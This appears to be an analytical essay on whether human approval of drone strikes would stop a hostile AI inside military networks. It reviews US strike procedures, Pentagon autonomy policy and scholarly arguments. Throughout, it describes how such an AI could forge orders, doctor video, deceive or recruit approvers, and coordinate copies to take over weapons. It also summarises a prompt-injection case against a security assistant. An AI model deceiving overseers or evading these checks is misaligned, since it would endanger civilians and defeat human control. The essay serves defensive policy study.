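# Would Human Weapons-Release Authority Stop a Hostile AI with Network Access?

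## How a remote drone strike is approved

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry missiles or bombs. They normally fire only after a person acts, and with the larger ones that person may act only after several other people have agreed. Release authority is a named person's power to permit the firing of a weapon at a target. Commanders, military lawyers and diplomats have argued over it for years, and much of the argument concerns machines that would take the decision away from people. Even if people keep the decision and make it carefully and in good faith, they could base it on information written by an enemy.

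A hostile AI here means an AI system that pursues its own ends against its operators or the public and can act over computer networks. Suppose it has got into the networks a drone unit relies on. It can forge orders, so that a message seems to come from an officer who never sent it. It can alter displays, so that a screen shows an empty courtyard where there are people. It can also deceive people directly, for example by posing as a colleague or by slanting the advice of software the staff already trust. Assume that it cannot fire the weapon itself, because a person must release it. Whether this is true of real aircraft depends on their interlocks, the devices that block a release until someone sets the right switches. The question is how much protection the need for a person gives.

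Whether human weapons-release authority would stop a hostile AI depends on who has to approve a strike, what each of them checks, and how the facts reach them. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that the US Air Force flies by satellite link, is a good first example because the Air Force has publicly described how its strikes are approved.

### From first sighting to impact

That description comes from *Cleared hot*, which Thompson wrote for the public affairs office of the 432nd Wing, the unit that flies the aircraft. The article treats the older MQ-1 Predator, since retired, as still in service, so some details may have changed.

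A Reaper crew is two people in a cockpit in the United States, an officer who flies the aircraft and an enlisted sensor operator who works the camera and the laser. The U.S. Air Force's manual for these crews, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), allows a pilot to fly alone during the quiet phases of a mission but requires a sensor operator to run the laser when the crew uses live weapons. Rules of engagement govern everything the crew does with a weapon. These orders specify whom and what forces may attack, when, and with whose approval.

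A strike is either deliberate or dynamic. In a deliberate strike, staff nominate and vet the target in advance, and the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters that runs the air campaign in a region, confirms that the target is valid. Specialists called targeteers choose the weapon and estimate the damage to anything nearby, so much of the checking is done before the crew sees the target. In a dynamic strike, the target is found during the mission. An officer whom Thompson interviewed said that most of the wing's strikes were dynamic. Dynamic strikes follow the procedures for close air support, which are the same for a drone as for a fighter or a bomber.

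In rough outline, a dynamic strike begins when the crew finds what it believes is a valid target and the pilot tells a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who is qualified to direct aircraft against a target and clear the crew to fire. It can also begin with a JTAC calling the aircraft. While the pilot and the JTAC work out a plan, the JTAC consults the ground force commander. A targeteer estimates the collateral damage for the commander, and a judge advocate, a military lawyer, checks whether the strike complies with the law of armed conflict, including the proportionality rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. If the commander is satisfied on both counts, he still needs approval from the first one-star officer above him, who is the target engagement authority for that strike.

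After the strike is approved, the JTAC gives the crew a nine-line, the standard brief on the target and the attack. The pilot tells the sensor operator how they will deliver the weapon. The JTAC confirms the target and clears the crew to attack, the crew runs its checklists, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. If the weapon is a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator then keeps the laser on the target to guide the missile.

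The manual requires the crew of a drone carrying live weapons to stay two switch positions away from release until they intend to release a weapon. One switch is the master arm, which makes the weapons ready, and the other is the trigger. The pilot in command must announce each time he turns the master arm on or off, so the sensor operator knows when only the trigger prevents release.

The JTAC can call an abort before or after the weapon is released. Before release, the crew holds fire until the legal or collateral damage problem has passed and a new clearance arrives. After release, the sensor operator moves the laser spot to guide the weapon to a place where it will harm nobody. According to Thompson, the time from identifying a target to striking it ranges from a few minutes to several hours.

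### What each step checks

The table lists the steps of a dynamic strike. Thompson names the people and their duties but rarely describes what each person is looking at, so the last column is partly inferred from each person's place in the chain.

| Step | What it checks | Who checks | Where that person's information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Identity of the target | Pilot and sensor operator | The aircraft's cameras and radar, on screens; data links; radio |
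| Taking up the target | Identity of the target | JTAC | The crew's report, and either video or a direct view of the ground |
| Damage estimate | Expected harm | Targeteer | Imagery, the target's location and the choice of weapon |
| Legal review | Legality | Judge advocate | The staff's account of the target, the damage estimate, the rules of engagement |
| Commander's decision | Identity of the target, legality and expected harm | Ground force commander | The JTAC, the targeteer and the judge advocate |
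| Engagement approval | Whether the case for the strike is good enough | First one-star officer in the chain | The ground force commander's request |
| Nine-line and clearance | Identity of the orderer; agreement on which target | Pilot | The JTAC's words, over radio or another link |
| Trigger | Identity of the target, again | Pilot and sensor operator | The screens and links of the first step, plus the nine-line |
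| Abort | Whether the situation has changed | JTAC | Whatever view the JTAC has at that moment |

Most of these checks test whether the rules allow the strike given the reported facts, and few test whether the reports are authentic. This hardly matters on an ordinary day, when the video is genuine and nobody is impersonating the general, but it matters more than anything else in the table when a hostile AI is on the network.

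If the AI has removed several people from the picture of the courtyard described earlier, the targeteer working from that picture will produce a low estimate of civilian casualties. The judge advocate weighs that estimate against the value of the target and finds the strike proportionate, which it would be if the courtyard were empty. The commander relies on both of them, and the one-star officer relies on the commander. All four have done their jobs properly. A second lawyer or a stricter general would not have helped unless one of them had another way of knowing who was in the courtyard.

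To identify a target, the crew and the JTAC examine evidence about the world, not just a colleague's summary of it. The U.S. Air Force manual requires the crew to positively identify the target before release. For training flights, it lists several ways to do this: rounds that mark the spot, infrared pointers, radar, the targeting camera, map plots, data links, and a "talk-on", in which a JTAC describes the scene over the radio until the crew is looking at the right thing. If a crew uses several of these and they conflict, somebody may stop and ask why. But the number of cues matters less than the number of separate routes by which they arrive. The crew needs an independent channel, a source of information that an intruder in the main network cannot also alter.

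A JTAC who is looking at the building through binoculars has a view of his own. It's not obvious that a Reaper crew always has such a person at the other end. At one point Thompson puts the JTAC "on the ground", at another he puts the ground team inside a joint operations center, where people may well be watching the drone's own video. In the second arrangement the JTAC and the crew are two pairs of eyes on one picture. (The JTAC is still worth having there. Two people can catch each other's misreadings of a true picture, and probably do so often.)

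The officers in Thompson's article are proud of the Reaper's endurance, with good reason. A crew that can follow a target for hours learns far more about who it is than a jet pilot who passes overhead. Those hours also give a forger more chances to make a mistake, but if the forgery is good, watching it for longer only makes the crew more certain that what it shows is real.

The remaining check is the identity of the person giving the order. In Thompson's account, the JTAC clears the crew to attack, but Thompson does not discuss how the crew knows that it is the JTAC. Military units have authentication codes for that purpose. These can show that a speaker is who he claims to be but not that what he says is true, so a real JTAC who was misinformed would pass.

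The approval chain guards against the ordinary dangers of an air campaign: strikes on the wrong house, unlawful orders, impatient commanders, and civilians left out of the count. Its limits don't mean its designers were careless. The communications system and the people who secure it are mainly responsible for keeping the information reliable, and the approvers work from whatever that system delivers.

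### In the loop, on the loop, and the American rule

Most public discussion sorts weapons by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop does not engage until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop engages unless a supervisor stops it. The Reaper has a human in the loop. The difference is large for the adversary described above. It would only have to keep a supervisor on the loop from acting, and a screen on which nothing looks wrong might be enough. When a person is in the loop, the adversary has to get that person to take a particular action against a particular target, usually after they have talked to several others.

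DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should drop this vocabulary. One of his complaints is that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on how the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. His other complaint, which bears more directly on a deceived operator, is that "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person has to know or do. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who has studied the target all morning. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do it that some critics count him as out of the loop.

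DiNapoli cites the scholar Peter Asaro, who holds that a legitimate lethal decision needs a trained, well-informed and accountable person with enough time to deliberate. Reaper crews have the training and often the time. The hostile AI would use its three powers to keep them from being well-informed.

The official American rule does not require a human in the loop to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, interprets the phrase as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which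 can then operate by itself.

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human input. If it is designed so that an operator can break off an engagement, it is "operator-supervised", which is roughly what people mean by "on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser. That exclusion seems to apply to the Hellfire in Thompson's account, but not to the aircraft that carries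 it.

The United States requires human approval of each target for some weapons but not for others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the country does not ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

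The Department of Defense's definition of a weapon's "failure" includes enemy cyber-attacks, spoofing and decoys. The department requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm an unauthorised party could do. It also requires screens that trained operators can readily understand and that give them clear feedback on the state of the system. These are good requirements, but a readable screen can still show false information.

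Its definition of an "unintended engagement" doesn't clearly cover a strike by a deceived crew. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A crew that fires at a bus because its screen shows a missile launcher did intend to hit the object in its crosshairs. The more sensible reading is probably that the crew intended to hit a launcher, which would make the strike on the bus unintended.

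The directive also excludes autonomous systems that operate in cyberspace. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that other policies covered those systems (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The human-judgment rule would therefore not apply to an AI agent that the Pentagon ran for cyber operations, no matter which military networks it entered.

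The directive's wording may change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would write a requirement for human judgment into statute. The House's defence bill would have the Pentagon update the directive, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the path to final passage of the new rules as uncertain.

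### When the crew is one person

The approval chain for a small drone can be very short. One soldier can launch and fly a small armed drone or a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it has a target and destroys itself in the strike. The same soldier finds, identifies and attacks the target, often using a single video feed. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to this soldier as they do to a Reaper crew, and Directive 3000.09 makes no exception for small weapons. But a commander may have approved a type of target in a certain area beforehand, and the soldier may not be able to reach a lawyer or targeteer in the minutes available. It is hard to establish how often that happens, and the American services seem to have published nothing about it as clear as Thompson's article on the Reaper.

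DiNapoli quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the office that defends against small drones, as telling reporters at a 2021 briefing on such aircraft that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". His remark is better evidence about shooting small drones down than about attacking with them.

A lone operator is a weaker safeguard than a Reaper crew in one respect, because the AI has only one person to fool and nobody else is on the line to say that the picture looks odd. But a soldier who flies a drone by a direct radio link, over ground he can see for himself, may depend much less on the networks that the AI has entered. He may also not need an order from a distant headquarters, which leaves less to forge. If he instead works in a bunker with a headset and a stream of targets from a shared computer system, he depends on the network as a Reaper crew does, but has no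 colleagues to question what he sees.

Loitering munitions raise a further difficulty because the human decision can come some time before the strike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* does not count a munition as autonomous if it waits for the right moment to hit a target that a person has already chosen. The Department of Defense likewise classes "fire and forget" homing weapons as semi-autonomous, on the understanding that crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target. In both cases a person has chosen the target, but if the weapon has no link back to its operator, there is no equivalent of the Reaper's second abort, and a soldier who learns a minute after launch that the order was false cannot stop the strike.

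The Pentagon is planning for many more of the cheaper weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command is meant to build up unmanned forces that are cheap and quick to expand. It is due to reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027. An approval chain with a targeteer, a lawyer and a general suits an aircraft that can watch one house all afternoon, but it seems unlikely that any staff would go through it for every small drone in such a force.

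## The case that human approval would stop a hostile AI

Defenders of human approval can concede that a hostile AI might fool some operators. Their case requires only that it could not fool enough people for long enough to cause large-scale harm. The AI might bring about one or several wrongful strikes, they argue, but people would see the results, compare notes and stop firing while the harm was still small.

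Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes the fullest case of this sort. He had earlier worked at the Pentagon, where he helped set its policy on autonomous weapons. He asks what happens when a weapon goes wrong, whether through a bug, bad luck or a hacker, and compares weapons that wait for a person's approval before each engagement with weapons that don't. Much of his argument also applies to an AI with aims of its own, though he wasn't writing about one.

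### The person as a fail-safe

Scharre's argument depends on damage potential, his term for the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person corrects it. It is roughly the harm from one engagement multiplied by the number of engagements before someone steps in. A bigger warhead, more ammunition, a faster rate of fire and a longer reach all raise it. Human approval reduces the number of engagements, to as few as one if the weapon has to stop and wait after every shot.

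To show this, Scharre imagines the same fault in four weapons that attack enemy radars: each mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has picked. A faulty one can do damage only in a small area, and the crew can decide not to fire another. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches on its own for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air, but each can hit only one thing. A hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and needs no approval to fire is the worst of the four, because it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each of that drone's shots, he thinks its potential for damage would be about as limited as the HARM's.

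The difference grows with the size of the force. Identical weapons run identical software, so a hacker who can get into one can probably get into the rest. People vary more, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, because the operator keeps one bad engagement from leading straight to the next. Defense One (2015) had already described a hacked weapon with no human in the loop, which would keep firing until it ran out of ammunition or the enemy destroyed it.

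The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops faster than people could intervene. This gives commanders a reason to keep human approval even if ethical arguments don't persuade them.

Scharre calls it "a strange choice" to protect a weapon from hackers by cutting its radio link. Although a weapon that receives no commands can't receive a forged one, it could still pick up malicious software during maintenance, and nobody could take back control once it was in the air. Hackers might get in less often, but they could do far more harm when they did.

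Scharre writes that people may learn of a failure only after it has happened, and that their value lies in limiting what follows. He also assumes, in a footnote, that the operator has enough information to make an informed decision and isn't approving as a formality. That is a fair assumption about a weapon with a bug, but a hostile AI would be working to make it false.

### What people did in three real cases

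Scharre's best example comes from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, two American F-15E jets went to destroy a Serbian radar with a bomb that a crew member steers using video from a camera in its nose. The crew launched it at coordinates headquarters had supplied. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the bomb diverted it into an empty field. The official target was wrong, and the last person in the chain caught the error, as the argument predicts. But he caught it because the camera showed him the real scene, and an AI that could alter the picture could have removed the steeple.

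In September 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had set off the satellite warning. This is good evidence that a person can reject a false display using only what he already knows about the world, which no intruder can edit. But this false alarm was accidental, and someone designing one to fool Petrov would have thought about how many missiles he expected to see.

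The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives more mixed evidence. An American Patriot air-defence battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the system that should have marked the jet as friendly also failed. The operator approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto him. Nine days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

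Scharre argues that human control still kept these accidents from becoming a massacre, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. That seems right, given that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties past sixty batteries. Defense One adds that the crews could physically reach the system and disable it. But the correction was slow and incomplete. After the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby. The operator of the second battery reacted to a false missile track by bringing the battery to readiness while it was in an automatic mode. This caused it to fire without anyone really approving the shot. The Army also had the advantage that an air force notices when one of its own planes doesn't return, and a hostile AI would try to take that advantage away.

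### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV carried, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was answering questions about a revised targeting doctrine under which machines would start actions while people monitor them.

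That is more than Directive 3000.09 requires, but it is an assurance about how the department uses its own AI, and it doesn't explain how a commander would recognise an AI that had stopped obeying. The official didn't say which decisions count as "critical". On the same day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster, and said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Commanders may well catch more mistakes if the agents are sound, but if one of the agents were hostile, it would be supplying information that commanders rely on to make those decisions.

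Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, also holds that a human is always in the loop, but he means something different by it. In his view people control even a weapon that picks its own targets, because people design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to launch it. He thinks policy has paid too much attention to what an operator can do after launch and too little to what a commander must do before it. His employment principles are a proposal and not official policy. They rest on four pillars:

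- **Certification:** the people who plan for and launch these weapons would need specific training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. Deveraux warns against keeping that power at the very top, which would make the weapons too hard to use.
- **Restrictions:** commanders would set flight paths, areas, types of target and a limit on how long a weapon may operate without human contact.
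- **Accountability:** a commander would answer for unintended engagements, and units would have to investigate and report them, perhaps to a shared database like the one the military uses for aviation accidents.

Deveraux wants to make autonomous weapons usable, which conflicts with relying on human approval of every shot, but two of his pillars would help against a hostile AI. Restrictions would limit where and for how long a captured weapon could operate, provided that the AI could not rewrite them. Reports to people outside the unit could reveal a pattern that no single crew would see, such as strikes in different places that all relied on the same faulty source. Delegating release authority to lower commanders would weaken protection, since fewer people would look at each strike.

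### The premises

Put together, the case against a hostile AI has five premises:

1. People load, fuel and launch the weapons.
2. Crews know what their mission is for and can refuse an order that makes no sense.
3. The people who approve a strike talk to one another.
4. Each strike gives someone a fresh chance to notice that something is wrong.
5. One approval releases only a limited amount of force, so mass killing would need a great many approvals.

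If all of these hold, the AI may cause some wrongful deaths, but people will catch it before it can kill on a large scale.

Weapons need people to load and fuel them, and this physical requirement is probably the strongest part of the case. It does little to prevent the first strike, because ground crews routinely load missiles without asking what the targets are. Once somebody raises the alarm, though, the crews can stop work, and a forged message can't launch a missile that is still in its crate. Aircraft already in flight are harder to stop. Scharre notes that people on a ship or a base can disable a weapon by hand, while remote operators control theirs through software, which the same intruder may have reached.

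The limit on what one approval can release is also mainly physical, set by the size of the warhead, the number of missiles on the aircraft and whether the aircraft is truly unable to fire without consent. That limit can still be high. NDTV's story mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Whatever the investigators conclude about its cause, an AI that could choose which buildings to hit would not need hundreds of approvals to kill hundreds of people.

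Refusal depends on human alertness. Scharre's examples are a radio order to attack friendly forces, which a soldier might dismiss as a clumsy trick, and target coordinates that turn out to be the soldier's own base. Most soldiers would refuse both. A competent forger would ask for something ordinary, such as a strike on a house much like the one the crew struck last week, and the crew would have no obvious reason to object. Scharre knows that attention can lapse. HughPickens.com, in *New Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes him as saying that the person "can't be just a cog in the loop".

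Whether approvers confer depends partly on where they are and partly on how alert they are. Two officers in one room can talk without a network, but officers on different continents need one. In both cases, one of them still needs an independent channel.

Each strike creates a new chance that the AI will be discovered, but only if an alert person receives news from the ground. If every strike carried even a modest, independent risk of exposure, a long campaign would almost certainly fail. The case for human approval is therefore much stronger against mass killing than against a single murder. The risks are independent only if people don't all learn about the strikes from the same corrupted source.

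RAND, an American research institute, published a study in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction, but it offers only indirect evidence here. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and his summary does not discuss drones or the people who approve strikes. In the nuclear scenario, he assumes the AI can launch more than 12,000 warheads and considers only whether anyone would survive. The team did conclude that an AI would need control of key physical systems and the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. This suggests that the need for human cooperation is an obstacle, though Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI able to overcome it. Extinction is also much harder to cause than mass killing,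 and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, an AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, and that an AI in that position would be in no hurry. That may be true, but the case for human approval concerns an earlier stage, when people still hold the weapons and can refuse to use them.

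### What must be true for the argument to succeed

Human approval could prevent mass killing even if nobody spots the first forgery, if four conditions hold. The weapons must be unable to fire without a person's consent, even after an intruder has changed their software. Each approval must release little enough force that a few mistakes don't amount to a massacre. Accurate news of what the strikes did must reach someone who can halt them, by a route the AI does not control, before many more follow. That person's order to stop must then get through, or people near the weapons must be able to disable them or refuse to load them.

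A person with the power to refuse can prevent even one wrongful strike only if they have an independent view of the target before the weapon is fired, have enough time to study it, and doubt what the screen shows enough to check that view.

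## The case that human approval fails on a compromised network

Critics of human approval can accept most of what Scharre says about bugs and still think approval offers little protection against a hostile AI. Unlike a bug, an AI that cannot fire a missile itself has every reason to deceive the person who can. That person decides from evidence sent over a network, so an AI that controls the evidence can get them to approve the wrong strike in good faith.

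The doctored picture of the courtyard worked this way, and everyone who relied on it did their job properly. Better training would not have changed their decision, because they would still have seen the same picture.

On this view, the approval can even help the attacker. A deceived commander's order is authentic, so it passes the checks that a forged order would have to get past, and everyone below him has good reason to carry it out. Investigators would find records of a proper request, legal review and clearance, so they may take longer to suspect the network.

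### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a party with authority that is led to use it on behalf of someone who has none. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* takes the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true".

The deputy was a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record how customers used the programming language. That directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

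Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but couldn't specify which authority it was using for a given file. Nobody had stolen a password or altered the compiler. Programmers could have made it refuse certain file names, but they would have had to update the list whenever anyone added a sensitive file. Hardy preferred a capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would have had to give it a token for that file, which he didn't have.

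In a drone strike, the person with release authority is the deputy. The AI has no such authority, but it can supply the description of the target, much as the customer supplied the file name. The comparison is imperfect because Hardy's compiler failed to distinguish its own authority from the customer's, while a commander knows the authority is his own and is mistaken about the facts. Unlike a compiler, a commander can also find a request odd and telephone somebody, and much of the hope for human approval depends on that ability.

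Hardy's remedy therefore solves only part of the problem. A mechanism like a capability could tie an approval to one target and one attack, so that an intruder could not use the approval for one house to attack another. It would not help if the commander had approved the attack because of false information.

### Software between the sensor and the approver

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Kerstin Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how cyber operations could affect autonomous weapons. Many of the weaknesses it describes already exist in conventional weapons. After a review in 2014, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, concluded that nearly all the systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. Vignard, like Scharre, warns that every weapon of one class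 may share a software flaw. Jamming can cut a weapon's communications, and commercial components may contain errors or deliberate back doors. Requiring human approval removes none of these weaknesses, though it may limit how an intruder can exploit them.

Other weaknesses are unique to autonomous weapons, or worse in them. An operator who has lost contact with a weapon can't tell whether someone has tampered with it, and the longer it stays out, the more time an intruder has. Even the designers of a learning system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. An attacker can corrupt the data such a system learns from, or make changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice but that cause the system to misclassify it. Vignard also points out that operators who get used to a weapon making clever, unexpected moves lose one way of noticing that it has gone wrong.

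Some of Vignard's points support the defenders of human approval. She regards a person who can intervene as a redundant safety feature, which designers remove when they make a weapon too fast or too opaque to supervise. She also thinks one subverted attack might lead a military to ground a whole class of weapons, the kind of halt the defenders count on. But she adds that decision aids, the software that helps staff interpret incoming data, could be open to the same manipulation. Her example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that picks out objects of interest in imagery. She spends only one paragraph on this point and cites no attack on such a system. If she is right, a weapon that needs human approval can still have some of an autonomous weapon's weaknesses, through the software that informs the person.

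*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes how human approval could fail without a break-in. In an example constructed to explain the paper's method, an AI assistant sorts alerts for a company's security staff. An attacker without a password plants text on a web page that the assistant will read during an investigation. The assistant mistakes the text for an instruction and rates a serious intrusion as harmless. This makes it a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. A person must still approve any destructive action, but the assistant ranks the alerts and recommends which to close. An analyst who relies on it may never look at the serious alert, and can be tricked into misusing their own authority too.

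Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that testers should treat human oversight as a security control that can fail, and should find out when it does. By their account, a reviewer is a stronger control if he:

- can see where each piece of information came from (its provenance);
- has independent evidence;
- understands how uncertain the AI's output is;
- has the time and the authority to challenge it.

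Workload, the quality of the explanations and interface design also affect how well human approval works. The person approving a weapons release is a weaker safeguard if the AI's output is their main source of information.

On a compromised network, most of these conditions depend on independent evidence. An intruder who can change a picture may also be able to change the label that gives its source. Someone with no other evidence to check gains little from extra time, and may have the authority to object but no reason to use it.

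Their method would suit a drone unit fairly well. Testers would first define the failure, such as approving a strike on a building that true information would have shown to be full of civilians. They would state what the imagined attacker could alter, run crews through the scenario with true information, then repeat it with altered information and count the approvals. Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no such count, and they list testing human reviewers as an open research problem. They also warn that a test without failures covers only the scenarios tried. Their work therefore doesn't establish that approvers would fail, but it does give a reason to ask any military that relies on approvers to stop an intruder how often they catch one in trials.

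### An adversary with millions of staff

Writers on AI risk usually worry about something larger than one false target. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems are working together to overthrow humanity and asks only whether they could win, leaving their reasons for other essays. He thinks they could, even if each were no more capable than a skilled person.

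The reason is the number of copies that could run at once. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. By his reckoning, that is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included.

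Since the copies would have no bodies, they would rely heavily on hacking and persuasion. Karnofsky imagines them recruiting people through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later, and using those people to rent servers and property. He also imagines "fakery", in which the AIs use a company's servers for their own purposes while everything the company can see suggests they are earning it money. With enough copies, they might eventually take control of people's weapons.

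Karnofsky doesn't discuss who approves a strike, and in some of his scenarios AIs already operate military drones. But the fakery he describes resembles the false display that a drone crew might face. Keeping the video, radio reports, logs and messages from colleagues consistent for hours would take a lot of work, and a human intelligence service has limited staff for it. An AI with millions of copies, as in Karnofsky's scenarios, would have few such limits and could keep up the deception for longer.

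An AI that recruits people could also corrupt a channel that no hacker can reach. If an officer telephones a colleague at another base to check a report, and the colleague is working for the AI, the officer may get a false answer even over a secure line.

Karnofsky answers the objection that people would see warning signs by arguing that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly. He expects hostile AIs to mostly behave themselves until they have a real chance of winning. If he is right, there might be no wrongful strikes for people to learn from until the AI was ready for a large attack.

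Karnofsky calls his detailed scenarios speculative, and much of his argument depends on the assumption that AIs everywhere would cooperate against people. Without that assumption, many of the AI copies would be working for the defenders. Having many copies also doesn't guarantee access. Even a million copies can't change what a soldier sees through binoculars, though they might persuade him to lie about it.

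### Whether engineering controls would help

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed several controls in two 2026 articles for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He objects that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism that makes a machine wait for it. He cites an intrusion campaign that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got a model to treat their requests as authorised defensive work. The model then carried out most of the intrusion against about thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside an AI are not enough, because whoever shapes its inputs can often shape what it treats as permitted.

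He would put the decisive check outside the AI, at the point of action and preferably anchored in hardware. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation had not arrived. The need for approval would rise with the stakes. A drone could reposition itself or collect data on its own, but it would need a person's explicit consent for a strike that risked irreversible harm.

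Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute proposes a rule for weapons whose information has become unreliable because of jamming or decoys: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon would give up a permission at once and regain it only after good evidence had persisted, an independent source had confirmed it, or an operator had given fresh input, in a mix that depends on the mission. Otherwise an enemy could let one clean signal through at a chosen moment and make the weapon ready to fire again. Oktenli answers the objection that enemies would jam all the time by arguing that a weapon without permission to engage could still navigate, watch and track a target, and that letting it fire on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming.

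These controls would be useful against an AI that had taken over a weapon's software, but much less useful when the commander has false information. The outside mechanism can confirm that somebody authorised the strike, so it would allow one that a deceived commander had authorised. Provided the AI can't compromise the mechanism as well, it would still need the commander's authorisation, and the case for human approval depends on that.

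A default to inaction works well against confusion. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a US Army manual that describes two kinds of deception. One increases an opponent's uncertainty and causes delay or paralysis, while the other reduces it and leads to a mistaken decision. If doubt stops a strike, an AI can't cause a wrongful one merely by sowing doubt, although it could stop a unit from defending itself. But if the AI makes a commander sure of something false, he will consent well before the pause runs out.

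The rule about stakes has a similar gap, because someone must know what is near a target before deciding how much approval it needs. Requiring a signal to persist helps filter out one that flickers, but a forged signal will pass for as long as the forger sustains it. Fresh input from an operator watching the same false feed adds nothing. Oktenli also wants a permission to lapse if the evidence behind it changes before the weapon fires. Like Hardy's capability, this would make it harder to switch targets after approval. Of all his measures, only independent corroboration directly addresses the problem of a deceived approver.

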